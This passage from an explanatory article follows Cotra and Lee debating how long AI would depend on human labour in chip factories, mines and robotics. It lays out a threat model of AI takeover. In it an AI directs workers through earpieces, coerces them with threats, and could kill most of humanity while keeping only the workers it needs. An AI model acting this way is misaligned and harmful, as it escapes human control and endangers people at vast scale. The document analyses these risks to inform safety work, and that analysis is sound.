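Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things that no textbook contains, such as which settings a particular machine needs. In 2023 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC postponed production at its first factory in Arizona because it could not find enough skilled workers there, and it brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. The factory has since opened, so experienced workers can pass this knowledge on, but in Lee's scenario they would all be gone.

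Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI systems to do this work, because it is profitable. AI systems may also become such good learners that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Collier agreed that automating the work would be profitable, since chipmakers are struggling to meet demand and lack trained staff. Lee was less sure that labor was limiting production. He suspected that chip factories had already automated most of their routine tasks and kept people for the unusual ones.

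Trial and error would take longer in a chip factory than in a computer program, because a mistake can ruin weeks of production. The power would also have to stay on while the machines learned. Chips depend on mines, chemical plants and transport, where companies may have less reason to pay for automation. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the work that hasn't been automated, so the argument again depends on how well robots can use their hands and make repairs.

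### People with earpieces

Until robots can do everything, an AI might direct people to do the rest. Cotra described workers who would wear head cameras and follow an AI's instructions through earpieces, so they would need no expertise. Al-Sibai reports in *Anthropic Researchers Warn That Humans Could End Up Being “Meat Robots”* that Trenton Bricken of Anthropic described almost the same arrangement, with people as "human meat robots". His colleague Sholto Douglas added that he was not saying AI systems would want this.

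Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything a person does. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand people would be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee first said it would take tens of millions, then said he did not know whether it was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. He argues that many people would be needed because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. If an AI needs copper from a mine in Chile where robots do 99% of the work, someone still has to be there to do the other 1%. Similar jobs exist up telephone poles, in crawl spaces and in forests.

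Even if Lee's estimate is right, most people would have little protection. Suppose an AI needed 20 million workers, and each of them depended on nine other people for food, medicine and so on. That would be 200 million people, or about 2.5% of humanity, so the AI could in principle do without the other 97.5%. Killing only that 97.5% would be very hard in practice, since neither a pandemic nor a nuclear war would selectively spare the copper miners and their families. The survivors might also refuse to work for whatever had killed everyone else. Lee hopes people would not put up with such an arrangement, but many perpetrators in Rwanda said they had obeyed out of fear, and an AI could threaten people too.

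Refusal would be less likely to work if an AI needed fewer people. A strike by 20 million people could stop the machines, but Cotra points out that an AI that needed only hundreds or thousands might find enough willing helpers or coerce enough workers.

### The signs each would watch for

Cotra and Lee would both change their minds if robots developed differently than they expect, and they agree on several signs to watch. Cotra would like graphs of how robot hands are improving and how many humanoid robots factories make. She would also follow general-purpose robot software, such as Google DeepMind's, which can cope with small changes in a robot's surroundings. If this software stopped improving over the next few years, she would expect the robot path to take longer.

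Lee would watch how many humanoids there are, what they can do, and above all their cost and how easily people can repair them. Large numbers of cheap, reliable robots would impress him even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign other machines to have bigger knobs. Production is growing fast, but few humanoids work in factories yet, so the sign he is looking for has not clearly appeared.

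Cotra and Lee would interpret specialised robots differently. If factories added many more fixed arms and driverless lorries but few humanoids, Cotra would still see progress, because machines would be doing more of the work that AI depends on. Lee would see evidence that people remained essential, because somebody would have to carry parts to the arms and unload the lorries. He expects automation to reach 95% or 99% of the work in many jobs and then stop there for a long time.

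### While machines still need people

Machines' need for human labour limits how many people they can kill only while that need lasts, and even now it restrains only an AI that is trying to keep itself running. Lubitz did not need to survive his attack, and an AI that was not trying to survive could start a nuclear war or a pandemic and then stop working when the power failed. It would probably leave survivors, as RAND found, but it could have killed most of humanity by then. To do so, it would still need people's help or control of systems that people now guard.

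Cotra also warns that the danger can begin before AI systems are self-sufficient. She thinks they could take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for important physical work. They would then have a reason to keep those people alive, though not necessarily to treat them well, and that reason would disappear once robots could do the work.

One of Lee's readers proposed prolonging this limit by banning robots dexterous enough to maintain themselves and other robots, and thought the ban would be easier to enforce than rules for software. It would have to apply worldwide, since a country that broke it would gain cheap labour, and countries that complied would go without useful machines. Cotra instead expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate their own work. She thinks regulation and habit will delay them by no more than a couple of years once the technology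 is good enough.

Counting the people whose work keeps today's AI running would make it easier to judge how much protection remains. Cotra guesses that there are tens of millions. She would like researchers to examine every stage from the mines to the power stations, record which tasks people still do, and repeat the count as the number falls.
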